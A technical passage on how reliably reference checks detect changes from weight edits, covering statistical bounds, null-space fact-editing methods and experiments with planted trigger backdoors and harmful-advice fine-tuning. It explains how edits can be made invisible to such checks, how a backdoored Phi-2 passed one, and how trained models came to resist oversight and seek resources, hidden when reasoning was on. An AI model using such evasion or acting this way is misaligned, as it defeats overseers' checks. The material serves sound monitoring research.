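If the list contains some prompts of a kind, but too few, the developer can correct for this by giving them more weight. According to Kim and colleagues, this correction requires that every input that could fail in use has some chance of being selected for the test. Weighting cannot make up for prompts that had no chance of selection.

The bound depends heavily on whether we count prompts or tokens. If each of eight prompts has 200 positions, the check produces 1,600 KL values, and using 1,600 in the formula instead of 8 lowers the bound from 31% to 0.19%. But the 200 positions in a prompt share a language, a topic and a task. If an edit disturbed only Welsh, none of the 200 positions in an English prompt would show the change.

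Prompts can be correlated when a developer writes many versions of one question. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of items in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between items within a group. Suppose 1,000 prompts consist of 40 questions with 25 versions each, and the correlation is 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the prompts are equivalent to about 294 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 1%. Kaur calls using this smaller number in the bound a rough approximation and recommends modeling the correlation directly.

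A test can also measure the wrong rate if it counts prompts instead of responses. Kaur cites a safety test in which Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The rate per response matters more to users, since responses are what they receive, but it can't be calculated from the published figures.

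Using the reference prompts to choose an edit also weakens the bound. Suppose a developer tries 20 candidate edits, each of which changes a different random 40% of prompts, and ships one that passes on a fixed list of eight. Each candidate has a 1.7% chance of passing (0.6^8), but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 29%. The developer would then report that the edit changed at most 31% of prompts, when the true figure is 40%. Replacing 0.05 with 0.05/20 in the formula accounts for the 20 attempts and raises the bound for eight prompts to 53%. Testing the chosen edit on fresh prompts avoids the problem.

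The selection effect is much stronger when unlearning trains the model to match the original on a retained text. This training has no count of attempts to put into the formula, so a check on that text doesn't bound how much the model changed on other text.

Developers may also watch results arrive and stop when the numbers look good enough. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) point out that a bound designed for a fixed number of tests is not valid when the results determine when testing stops. They construct a bound that remains valid no matter when the developer stops. This bound limits the probability that the next output will contain a kind of failure testers have not yet seen, so it can fall even after testers have found some failures and dealt with them. But if a developer deals with a failure by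 editing the weights again, the earlier results come from a different model.

### What an average KL leaves out

So far, this section has treated each prompt as either changed or unchanged. Most reference checks instead report an average KL, which can hide a complete change on one prompt. If 999 prompts have a KL of zero and one has a KL of 10 nats, the mean is only 0.01 nats. Yet a KL of 10 nats means that a token the original model was certain of now has a probability of about one in 22,000 in the edited model.

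Reporting the largest value alongside the mean would expose this case, but only because the affected prompt was on the list. A sample mean cannot by itself bound the mean over all prompts, because KL has no upper limit. If the original model gives a token probability 1 and the edited model gives it probability *q*, the KL is −ln(*q*), which grows without limit as *q* approaches zero.

Suppose 1,000 random prompts all have a KL of exactly zero. By the zero-failure bound, up to 0.3% of all prompts might still have changed. If no prompt could have a KL above 10 nats, the true mean could be as high as 0.003 × 10, or 0.03 nats, which is three times a threshold of 0.01. If the maximum KL were 100 nats, the mean could be as high as 0.3 nats, and without a maximum, the test would put no upper bound on the mean.

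One way round this is to use a measure that cannot exceed a known maximum. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

Total variation distance is the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others. If "Paris" falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and "Rome" rises from 0.10 to 0.20, the distance is 0.10, or ten percentage points. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes using it, alongside KL divergence, to compare the model a company serves with a reference version. Because the distance is always between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, limits how far the measured mean is likely to fall below the true one. With 1,000 random prompts, the true mean distance is at most 3.9 points above the measured mean, at 95% confidence.

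### From nats to shifted probability

Pinsker's inequality converts a KL value into a limit on total variation distance:

TV(p, q) ≤ √( KL(p ‖ q) / 2 )

At a position with a KL of 0.01 nats, the right-hand side is √0.005, or 0.071, so at most about 7 percentage points of probability can have moved. For the looser threshold of 0.1 nats, the limit is 22 points. The inequality also applies to averages, so a mean KL of 0.01 nats limits the mean shift to about 7 points. A single position may still have shifted by almost 100 points.

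A shift of 7 points is often harmless, but it can reverse a close decision. Suppose a model starts its reply with "Yes" at probability 0.55 and "No" at 0.45, and an edit swaps the two. The KL is

0.55 × ln(0.55/0.45) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.55) = 0.10 × ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.020 nats

If the model always picks its most probable token, everyone who asks this question now gets the opposite answer. If it samples, the share of "Yes" replies falls from 55% to 45%. This change has a KL divergence of 0.020 nats, which shrinks to 0.0002 when the check averages over 100 positions and the other 99 are unchanged. A smaller swap, from 0.535 to 0.465, has a divergence of 0.0098 nats, so it would pass a limit of 0.01 even if the check examined only that position.

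The KL can also be small when the edited model uses words that the original never would. Suppose the original gives some token a probability of zero, and the edited model gives it a probability *r* while scaling all the others down by the same factor. The KL is −ln(1 − *r*), which reaches 0.01 when *r* is just under 1%. An edit could therefore make a model begin nearly one reply in a hundred with a new word without exceeding 0.01 nats. Top-1 agreement would still be perfect, because the other tokens would keep their ranking.

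### From one token to a whole answer

Users read whole answers, and small differences at each token add up. By the chain rule, the KL between the two models' distributions over complete answers is the sum of the average KLs at each position:

KL(whole answers) = Σₜ E[ KL at position t ]

Here E is an average over answers sampled from the original model. If the average is 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token answer has a KL of 5 nats. Pinsker's inequality then limits the shift to 158 percentage points, which excludes nothing because a shift can't exceed 100.

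The sum equals the whole-answer KL only if the supplied text is sampled from the original model. The model's most probable answer is only one of many it could give, and a Wikipedia passage may be unlike anything it would write. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) estimate the whole-answer KL by sampling answers from the original model and adding up the exact KL at each position. They prove that this is never noisier than the usual method, which compares only the probabilities of the sampled tokens. A reference check already calculates the exact values, so a developer would only need to sample the text from the original model and add the values instead of averaging them.

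A total of 5 nats can correspond to an obvious change. For example, the edit that adds a new token could give it a probability just under 1% at every position. The KL would then be 0.01 nats per position, or 5 nats over a 500-position answer. The chance that the token is absent from all 500 positions is e^(−5), or 0.7%, so a token that the original model never writes would appear in more than 99% of the edited model's answers.

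The same total of 5 nats can also be harmless, if it comes from slight changes in the model's preference between "big" and "large" and between hundreds of similar pairs, which leave the meaning of the answers the same. But the whole 5 nats could also come from one word. If the original model was certain to write "not" at some point in the answer, a KL of 5 nats at that position means that the edited model writes it only 0.7% of the time. Averaged over 500 tokens, this is also 0.01 nats per token.

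## Edits that leave the reference prompts untouched by construction

An edit can change a model substantially and still give a KL of exactly zero at every position of every reference prompt. Constructing such an edit takes only some linear algebra. Popular methods for editing facts use the same algebra to protect the model's other knowledge, which affects how much more we can learn from a later reference check.

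### One layer and its keys

Much of a language model consists of linear layers, which multiply an input vector (a list of numbers) by a matrix of weights *W*. Researchers who edit facts in models call the input vector a key, because they treat the layer as a memory in which a key looks up a stored value. The layer receives one key *k* at each token position and outputs *Wk*.

An edit adds a matrix Δ to *W*, so the output moves by Δ*k*. In the simplest case, a rank-one edit, Δ is a column vector *v* times a row vector *u*ᵀ, and the output moves by

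Δk = v (u · k)

Here *u* · *k* is the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The vector *u* determines which keys the edit affects, and *v* determines how the edit changes the output. If *u* · *k* is zero, *u* and *k* are orthogonal and the output doesn't change, however large *v* is.

Suppose keys have three entries and the reference set has two positions, with keys (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). If *u* is (1, −1, 1), both dot products are zero, so the edit changes neither output. But on a prompt with the key (1, 0, 1), the dot product is 2 and the output changes by 2*v*. Multiplying *v* by a thousand would make that change a thousand times larger and still leave both reference outputs unchanged.

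If this is the only layer edited, the whole model gives the same predictions on the reference prompts. Earlier layers produce the same keys and the edited layer produces the same outputs, so later layers receive the same inputs. For this to hold, *u* should be orthogonal to the keys at every position the model reads, including positions the check doesn't score, because later layers combine information from earlier positions.

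Such a *u* always exists if the reference set has fewer positions than a key has entries. With *n* positions and keys of *d* entries, at least *d* − *n* independent directions are orthogonal to every reference key. In Llama-3-8B, the matrices that fact-editing methods usually change take keys of 14,336 entries. Eight prompts of 200 tokens produce at most 1,600 different keys, which leaves at least 12,736 independent directions orthogonal to all of them. If all the prompts begin with the same system message, the number is higher, because identical openings produce identical keys.

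An edit is unlikely to leave the outputs on the reference prompts exactly unchanged by accident, since a direction picked at random would have a non-zero dot product with almost every key. The danger comes from edits chosen using the reference prompts, and the zero-failure bound doesn't cover those edits.

The simplest gap is in the input embedding table, which has one row per token. The model looks up a row only when its token appears in the input, so if a token appears in none of the prompts, an edit can replace its row with any values and the check will show no difference. Eight prompts of 200 tokens contain at most 1,600 distinct tokens, so with a vocabulary of 128,000 they leave at least 98.75% of the rows untested. Some models also use this table to score output tokens. In those models, changing a row would alter that token's score at every position, so the check could detect the edit.

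### When the prompts do limit the edit

If the reference keys span the input space, meaning that every possible key is a weighted sum of them, any non-zero edit to the layer changes at least one reference output. The observed changes also give an upper bound on the size of the edit.

Write the reference keys as the columns of a matrix *K*, so that the columns of Δ*K* are the changes in the layer's output. Let σ be the smallest singular value of *K*. When the keys span the space, σ is greater than zero, and any row vector *r* satisfies ‖*rK*‖ ≥ σ‖*r*‖, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Applying this to each row of Δ, squaring and adding the rows gives

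‖ΔK‖ ≥ σ ‖Δ‖, and therefore ‖Δ‖ ≤ ‖ΔK‖ / σ

The size of the edit, ‖Δ‖, is at most the observed change divided by σ. The output on any other key *k* can change by at most ‖Δ‖ times the length of *k*.

This limit can allow edits much larger than the observed change. Suppose the reference keys are (1, 0) and (0, 0.01). They span the two-dimensional space, but σ is only 0.01. An edit with *u* = (0, 1) and a *v* of length 1 doesn't change the output for the first key and moves the output for the second by 0.01. A developer who observes a total change of 0.01 can conclude only that the edit's size is at most 1. Its actual size is 1, and it moves the output for the key (0, 1) by 1, a hundred times the observed change.

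A developer could calculate σ before making any edit, since it depends only on the prompts and the original model. Spanning is a yes-or-no test of whether the prompts are adequate for one layer, and σ measures how adequate they are. For the embedding table, spanning means that every token in the vocabulary appears at least once, and σ is then at least 1. Inner layers are harder to cover because real keys vary much more in some directions than in others. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) describes this variation as highly skewed, so many directions resemble the second entry in the example.

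Changes are also harder to detect because a reference check compares next-token predictions rather than one layer's outputs, and later layers may shrink a change before it reaches the predictions. Anyone who can record a layer's outputs in both models usually already has both sets of weights and can find Δ by subtraction.

For small edits, a similar formula applies to the predictions themselves. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, show that the mean KL on a reference set is approximately

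KL ≈ ½ δᵀ F δ

where δ lists all the changed weights and *F*, the Fisher matrix, measures how sensitive the original model's predictions on that set are to each combination of weight changes. If *F* gives a combination a value of zero, the check is blind to small edits of that kind. The formula also implies that KL grows with the square of the edit's size. A threshold a hundred times stricter, 0.0001 instead of 0.01, therefore excludes only edits down to a tenth of the size.

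### Editing several layers

An exactly invisible edit can span several layers. If the edit to an early layer leaves that layer's outputs on the reference prompts unchanged, the next layer receives its original keys, and a second edit can be orthogonal to those keys. But with several layers edited, we can no longer derive a limit on the size of the edit from the model's final outputs, because changes in two layers can cancel out on the reference prompts but on no others.

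Suppose a toy model has two steps and originally returns its input unchanged. An edit makes the first step double its input, and makes the second step subtract a quarter of its input's square from that input. The input 1 becomes 2 and then 2 − 1 = 1, as before. The input 2 becomes 4 and then 4 − 4 = 0, where the original model gave 2. A reference set containing only the input 1 spans the one-dimensional input space but does not detect the change.

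Small errors can also spread from one layer to the next. If the first edit is only nearly orthogonal to the reference keys, it slightly alters the keys that reach the second layer, and the second edit may respond to the altered keys. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) presents MEMIT, which spreads thousands of new facts over several layers. MEMIT edits the layers in order and recomputes the keys for the new facts after each edit, because each edit changes the inputs to later layers. This keeps the new facts accurate, but it doesn't correct for the shift in the keys of other prompts.

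### How fact editors use the algebra

ROME, the single-fact method mentioned earlier, makes a rank-one edit. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, take the key *k*\* at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over several short texts that end with the name. They then find an output that makes the model give the new answer, and set

u = C⁻¹ k*

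where *C* = *KK*ᵀ is estimated from keys in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying by *C*⁻¹ turns *u* away from directions in which Wikipedia keys are large and towards directions in which they are small.

In the two-dimensional example, the reference keys are (1, 0) and (0, 0.01). Suppose the fact to be edited has the key (1, 0.1), and its output must move by 1. The simplest choice, *u* = *k*\*, would move the first reference output by 0.99. Using *u* = *C*⁻¹*k*\* instead reduces that to 0.01 and raises the change in the second from 0.001 to 0.10, so both reference outputs are fairly stable. But on the key (0, 1), which the reference set barely represents, the change rises from 0.10 to 9.9, almost ten times the intended change to the fact.

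Liu, Si and colleagues found a similar amplification in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When they reworded a statement as a question or an instruction, the keys stayed similar (cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92, where 1 means the same direction), but the edit's effect on the output shifted by 26.1 on average. Replacing *C* with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, reduced the shift to 17.4. They were studying whether edits carry over to new wordings rather than side effects, but the mechanism is the same.

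They also argue that *C* isn't needed to protect unrelated subjects, because the keys of different subjects are already nearly orthogonal, with a similarity of about 0.04. If two keys have equal length and that similarity, an edit with *u* = *k*\* moves the other subject's output by only 4% of the intended change. This is a reason to expect small side effects on distant topics, but side effects on related facts may be larger because their keys can be more similar.

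MEMIT uses a preservation penalty. It chooses the edit that minimises

Σ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λ Σ ‖Δkⱼ‖²

The first sum runs over the new facts and measures how far the layer's outputs are from their targets *mᵢ*. The second runs over keys from ordinary text and adds up the squared changes in the layer's outputs for those keys. λ sets the balance between the two. MEMIT assumes that a random sample of inputs represents everything the layer already stores. The second sum is in effect a reference check on a single layer, built into the calculation of the edit.

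AlphaEdit replaces the penalty with a strict rule. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect protected keys *K₀* from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia and build a matrix *P* that projects onto their null space, the set of directions orthogonal to all of them. Using Δ*P* in place of Δ gives

ΔP K₀ = 0

so the edit leaves the layer's output on every protected key unchanged.

The protection can move the side effects elsewhere. In the three-dimensional example, the protected keys are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and their null space consists of multiples of (1, −1, 1). Suppose the fact to be edited has the key (1, 0, 0), and the edit starts with *u* = (1, 0, 0). This changes the output for the first protected key but not for the key (0, 0, 1). Projection turns *u* into ⅓(1, −1, 1), which leaves the outputs for both protected keys unchanged but cuts the effect on the target to a third.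 To store the fact fully, the method has to triple *v*. The output for (0, 0, 1), which the original edit didn't change, then changes as much as the target's. The original edit would fail a reference check on the two protected keys, while the projected edit would pass it.

*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) notes the same loss of strength, which is greatest when the target's key lies largely in the protected directions. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit based on the protected key closest to the target's. If the two keys have cosine similarity *c*, an edit of fixed size that leaves the protected key's output exactly unchanged can move the target's output by at most √(1 − *c*²) of what it otherwise could. At a similarity of 0.9 this is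 44%, so the edit may have to be 2.3 times as large to have the same effect.

### What a pass adds after such an edit

After an edit by one of these methods, a low KL on prompts resembling the protected set is weak evidence about other prompts, just as it is after unlearning that trains on retained text. ROME and AlphaEdit take their protected keys from Wikipedia, and WikiText-2, a common choice for reference checks, also consists of Wikipedia articles. ROME also uses a KL term to penalise changed predictions after "{subject} is a" while it searches for the new output. FisherEdit limits how much it changes the weights that matter for 1,000 questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, so stable answers to similar questions would be unsurprising.

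A failed check is more informative than a pass, because it reveals damage in the place where the method tried hardest to prevent it.

Fang and colleagues' stability test has this limitation because it uses factual prompts, which are close to what AlphaEdit protects. They compared internal representations on 1,000 of these prompts before and after 2,000 edits, and found that AlphaEdit kept their distribution almost the same while other methods shifted it. Their tests on six language tasks, including judging grammar and the sentiment of film reviews, are more independent, and Llama-3-8B kept its original performance on them through 3,000 edits.

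### How far the preservation extends

AlphaEdit's guarantee is only approximate even on the protected keys. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that these keys typically span the whole input space, which leaves no non-zero direction orthogonal to all of them. AlphaEdit therefore treats the keys as zero in directions where they are very small. These are the same directions that make σ small and the limit on an edit's size loose. Each edit leaks slightly into the protected outputs, and over 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B the total leakage grew, often exceeding MEMIT's. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) adds that a finite sample of keys can only estimate the null space of what the model knows.

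The projection may also do less than its theory suggests. Yang, Fu and colleagues found that in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit's default cut-off removes only a few dozen directions and leaves the rest open to editing. When they removed the projection but kept the method's penalty on edit size, scores for storing new facts and for specificity barely changed over most of the range they tested. Weakening the penalty made both scores collapse. A stricter projection improved specificity but made storing new facts much less reliable.

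Keeping an edit small limits its effect on every key of a given length, including keys nobody sampled, while projection protects only the sampled directions. But many small edits can add up to a large one. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) made up to 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. The edited matrices grew to more than ten times their original size under MEMIT and doubled under AlphaEdit.

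Suresh and Hariharan (2026) ran the most extensive test of AlphaEdit's limits in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. They reproduced AlphaEdit's main scores for storing facts and for specificity. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, specificity was almost unchanged on ZsRE (from 31.9 to 32.9) but fell from 89.5 to 69.0 on CounterFact, whose test questions concern subjects closely related to the edited ones. The two benchmarks score specificity differently, so the sizes of these changes aren't directly comparable. Still, the pattern fits the algebra, since related subjects can have keys close to the target's.

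The protection also weakened with more edits. Performance was stable up to about 3,000 edits but had deteriorated by 5,000, when Llama-3-8B preferred the new answer to the old one for only 49% of the edited facts, down from 99% at 2,000. GPT-J fell just as far but recovered to 98% by 10,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan don't know whether that recovery is real. They also found that edited models sometimes wrote incoherent text even when the probability-based scores matched the original paper's, and could not determine whether the edits or the published code caused this.

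AlphaEdit failed to store facts reliably in Phi-3 and Gemma-2. For Gemma-2, Suresh and Hariharan suggest that a normalisation step, which rescales the edited layer's output, breaks the assumptions behind the projection. That could explain the failure to store new facts. Normalisation alone can't break exact preservation, because rescaling an unchanged output on a protected key gives the same result as before. But if the projection lets that output change, rescaling can enlarge the change, and Gemma-2's specificity on CounterFact did fall, from 86 to 55.

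## Experiments in which a known change was planted

When an ordinary edit passes a reference check, the developer can't tell whether the edit changed nothing else or the check missed something. Researchers can settle this by planting a known change in a model and then running the check. Two studies from late 2026 did this, one using next-token KL and the other using written answers.

### A planted behaviour on eight prompts

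Tanveer altered several models so that each would write a chosen output when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. The study then compared the altered models with their originals on eight fixed reference prompts, using the worst-prompt limit of 0.01 nats. These are the six main comparisons:

| Altered model | Mean KL (nats) | Top-1 agreement | Passed the limit | Planted behaviour worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
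| Phi-2 | 0.000015 | 100% | yes | yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 0.0025 | 98.2% | no | no |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.124 | 90.8% | no | no |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.133 | 87.3% | no | yes |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.224 | 83.6% | no | no |
| Phi-4-mini | 4.678 | 80% | no | yes |

Phi-2 passed the check and would have passed with a limit a hundred times stricter, since its worst prompt had an average KL of about 0.000044. The planted behaviour depends on the trigger, so the check cannot detect it using prompts that lack the trigger. Even if the eight prompts had been a random sample, a clean result would have been compatible with changes to 31% of all prompts, and a rare trigger appears in far fewer.

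The planted behaviour also worked in Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini. The check would have led a developer to reject both models because the alteration had damaged their ordinary predictions. Phi-4-mini's perplexity on the reference prompts, for example, rose from about 33 to 10,894. Three other models failed the check even though their planted behaviour didn't work. In these six comparisons, then, the check measured how much the alteration disturbed ordinary text, not whether the model had acquired a new behaviour.

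DeepSeek-R1-1.5B would have passed on its mean KL of 0.0025, well under the 0.01 limit, but it failed because at least one prompt exceeded that limit. The eight per-prompt averages add up to about 0.02, so that prompt accounted for more than half of the total.

The study is too small to estimate how often such checks miss a planted change. It has one altered version of each model, and only three of the six carried a working behaviour. The models also differ in too many ways to establish why the check detected so little change in Phi-2. Tanveer presents the Phi-2 result as a limitation of this prompt set, not a general failure of monitoring for behavioural change. A direct comparison of the weights did show an obvious difference.

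### How much difference comes from noise

For comparison, Tanveer fine-tuned GPT-2 twice on WikiText-2 with the same settings but different random seeds, and planted no change in either copy. The mean KL between the two copies was 0.0566 nats, about 3,770 times the value for the altered Phi-2. The averages for individual prompts ranged from 0.030 to 0.103 nats, all above the 0.01 limit. The check would therefore reject a harmless rerun of training, even though it would pass a model with a planted behaviour.

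Tanveer cautions that this comparison isn't a calibrated noise level for Phi-2. GPT-2 is a much smaller model, and the figure comes from a single pair. It also reflects differences between two training runs, whereas a developer who edits a finished model has only one starting point.

A null test measures noise more directly, by comparing a model with itself. Lu and Ni (2026) ran identical Qwen3-8B weights on identical text in *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* Repeating the run with the same low-level software gave exactly the same numbers. Changing only the order in which the hardware added numbers produced differences of 0.17 to 0.22 nats per 768-token sequence, or roughly 0.0002 to 0.0003 nats per token. That is more than ten times the mean KL of the altered Phi-2. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that rounding error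 could hide a change of that size if the original and edited models ran on different software.

Written answers are much noisier, because a model usually picks its words partly at random. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, gave an unmodified model 40 hard mathematics and programming problems twice. Both attempts were right or both were wrong on only 31 problems.

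That study used two kinds of null test. One compared two sets of answers from the unmodified model, where a consistent difference would indicate a fault in the scoring or analysis. The other generated answers through more complicated software that, in theory, leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged. A difference there would indicate a fault in the software, and the test exposed two such faults during development. A developer checking a weight edit could similarly pass the original weights through the same saving and loading steps as the edited ones.

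### Known doses of harmful training data

In a second study, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) applied these methods to side effects of fine-tuning. Earlier research had found that training a model on narrowly harmful material can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Kaplan planted this kind of change in controlled amounts.

Each training set contained the same 6,000 medical questions. In one set all the answers were correct, and in the others a share of them, which Kaplan calls the dose, was subtly harmful. Because the questions and the amount of training stayed the same, only the harmful content varied. The main comparisons were between each model and the one trained at a dose of 0%, which separates the effect of harmful advice from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

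The main model was Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers or answer directly. Kaplan also tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no separate reasoning phase. Three sets of questions tested behaviour outside medicine:

- **Self-interest:** 30 questions, each in six wordings, on whether the model declines resources or influence that its task doesn't need.
- **Oversight:** 30 questions, each in six wordings, on whether it accepts being stopped or modified.
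- **Harmful requests:** 35 requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, which the model should refuse.

Another language model labelled every answer. On replies that took a clear position, its labels matched the reviewers' 96% of the time. The result for each set is the percentage of answers with the desired label. Like a KL check, this method measures how far apart two models are on a fixed list of questions, though it uses a different measure.

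Kaplan ran a null test on all 40 configurations (each a model with its settings) by having each one answer every question twice. On self-interest, the two rounds typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, about as many as chance alone should produce. The counts were 1 for oversight and 0 for harmful requests, so the test produced no more false positives than expected by chance.

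With reasoning on, the model trained at a 75% dose scored 1.2 points lower on self-interest than the 0% version. The 95% interval ran from 3.2 points lower to 1.4 points higher, so the difference was within noise. A second training run with a different seed gave a similar result.

### The smallest change the questions could detect

A result within noise is informative only if the test could have detected a change large enough to matter. Kaplan therefore reports a minimum detectable change, which is the smallest true change that the test would detect 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors. The standard error is the typical size of the random error in a measured difference.

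The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. In a conventional test at the 5% level, a measured difference counts as a change only if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true change were exactly that large, random error would put about half of all measurements below the threshold. For 80% of them to exceed it, the true change has to be 0.84 standard errors larger.

For Qwen at the 75% dose with reasoning on, the minimum detectable change in self-interest was 3.2 points. About 95% of its answers in this setting were the desired ones, so they varied little. With reasoning off, or with Llama, the answers were more mixed, and the minimum detectable change on the same questions was about 6.5 to 11 points.

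The harmful-request set was much less sensitive, detecting only shifts of 11 to 23 points. It has 35 questions in a single wording, so two rounds give 70 answers per model, compared with 360 for self-interest. A rough calculation shows the effect. If a model refuses 79% of requests and the 70 answers are independent, the standard error of a difference between two such models is

√(2 × 0.79 × 0.21 / 70) = 0.069

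or 6.9 points. Multiplying by 2.8 gives a minimum detectable change of 19 points. Asking both models the same questions removes some of the noise, and Kaplan's figure for the 75% dose with reasoning on was 14.7 points.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so bringing 14.7 points down to 5 would take about 300 questions instead of 35. Sampling more answers to each question also helps, but it can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having chosen only a few questions. In an example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

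The low sensitivity mattered in practice. With reasoning on, the unmodified Qwen refused 87% of harmful requests and the version trained on entirely correct medical advice refused 79%, a drop too small to distinguish from noise with 35 questions. With reasoning off, the same training lowered Qwen's refusal rate by 31 points, and it lowered Llama's by 19. Kaplan hadn't planned these comparisons and treats them as exploratory. They agree with earlier findings that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, a side effect a developer would want a check to catch.

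Even the full 400-prompt HarmBench set is small if harmful answers are rare. Kaur calculates that it has only a 19% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, and that an 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts per model. The set can still put a useful upper limit on one model's harm rate, which is easier than comparing two models.

### From "no difference found" to "shown equivalent"

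Two of Kaplan's comparisons show why failing to find a difference isn't enough to establish that nothing changed. The measured change was −1.2 points at the 75% dose with reasoning on, and −4.7 points at the 25% dose with reasoning off. Neither is statistically significant, because both intervals include zero. But the first result is compatible only with small changes, while the second is compatible with a fall of 9 points. The second also fits a steady decline at higher doses, so that change was probably real.

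*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that a non-significant result can mean that there is no meaningful difference, or that the data were too few or too variable to reveal one. An ordinary test assumes no difference and rejects that assumption only if the evidence is strong enough. A developer who wanted to find no difference could therefore improve the odds by asking fewer questions.

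An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the score has changed by at least some margin. The developer sets this margin in advance as the smallest change that would matter, such as 5 points in either direction. If the data rule out both a fall and a rise of at least 5 points in the true score, the developer can conclude that the change is smaller than 5 points. With too few questions, the data can't rule out both, so the developer can't draw that conclusion.

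The same rule can be stated with a confidence interval: the two models are equivalent if the 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin. It is a 90% interval because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error on its own side. Kaplan's results come out as follows:

| Comparison on self-interest | Measured change | 90% interval | Equivalence bound | Within ±5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
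| 75% dose, reasoning on | −1.2 | −2.9 to +0.9 | 2.9 | yes |
| 75% dose, reasoning on, second seed | −2.3 | −4.3 to 0.0 | 4.3 | yes |
| 25% dose, reasoning off | −4.7 | −9.2 to +0.3 | 9.2 | no |

The bound of 2.9 could be slightly too small. Kaplan ran the two models on different server instances, and scores for the same unmodified model varied between instances by up to about 3 points.

The margin has to come from a judgement about what matters. Drug regulators, for instance, accept a generic drug if the 90% interval for a ratio comparing it with the original lies between 0.80 and 1.25. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends choosing the margin before seeing the data, because otherwise a researcher can pick one just wide enough to succeed. Kaplan's earlier study did this, but in the later one Kaplan calculated the bounds after the experiments and had not fixed the 5-point margin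 beforehand. The 2.9 points are therefore better read as a description of the remaining uncertainty than as a test that the model passed.

Researchers seem to rarely state margins in advance. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performed as well as its original, and none had a numerical margin stated in advance.

Singh also gives a formula for the number of questions needed. Let *d* be the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, and let *m* be the margin. Then

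n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

When *d* is 12%, the median across the 1,707 comparisons Singh collected, the formula requires 1,855 questions for a margin of 2 points. Singh intends this number to give an 80% chance of success when the true difference is zero. The chance is actually about 60%, because random error can push the result past the margin in either direction and the formula accounts for only one. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the formula corrects this and raises the number of questions to about 2,570.

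Tanveer's KL threshold applies only to the eight measured values. It makes no allowance for prompts outside the list, so a reference check with such a threshold isn't an equivalence test. A developer could build an equivalence test by measuring total variation distance on random prompts. For 1,000 prompts, Hoeffding's inequality gives an allowance of 3.9 points, so the measured mean would have to be at most 1.1 points to show that the true mean shift is below 5.

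Two models can have equivalent average scores and still differ greatly on individual questions or kinds of behaviour. In 145 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model and the original had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Kaplan saw a similar effect in a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour. The overall score of the model trained on entirely harmful advice moved by only 2.6 points, which was within noise, but its self-interest score fell by about 18 points.

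### The same weights with reasoning switched off

At the 75% dose with reasoning on, Kaplan's model had a clean null test and a measured change of 1.2 points, below the 3.2-point change the questions could detect. When Kaplan switched off reasoning and asked the same weights the same questions, self-interest was 30 points worse than in the 0% version.

| Share of harmful training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
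|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest change, Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Self-interest change, Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Self-interest change, Llama | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

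Turning reasoning on also hid the behaviour the training had directly taught. At the 75% dose, the model gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions with reasoning off, but only 2% with reasoning on. A better scoring method wouldn't have helped, since a second judge that graded answers from 1 to 7 also found almost no change in self-interest with reasoning on.

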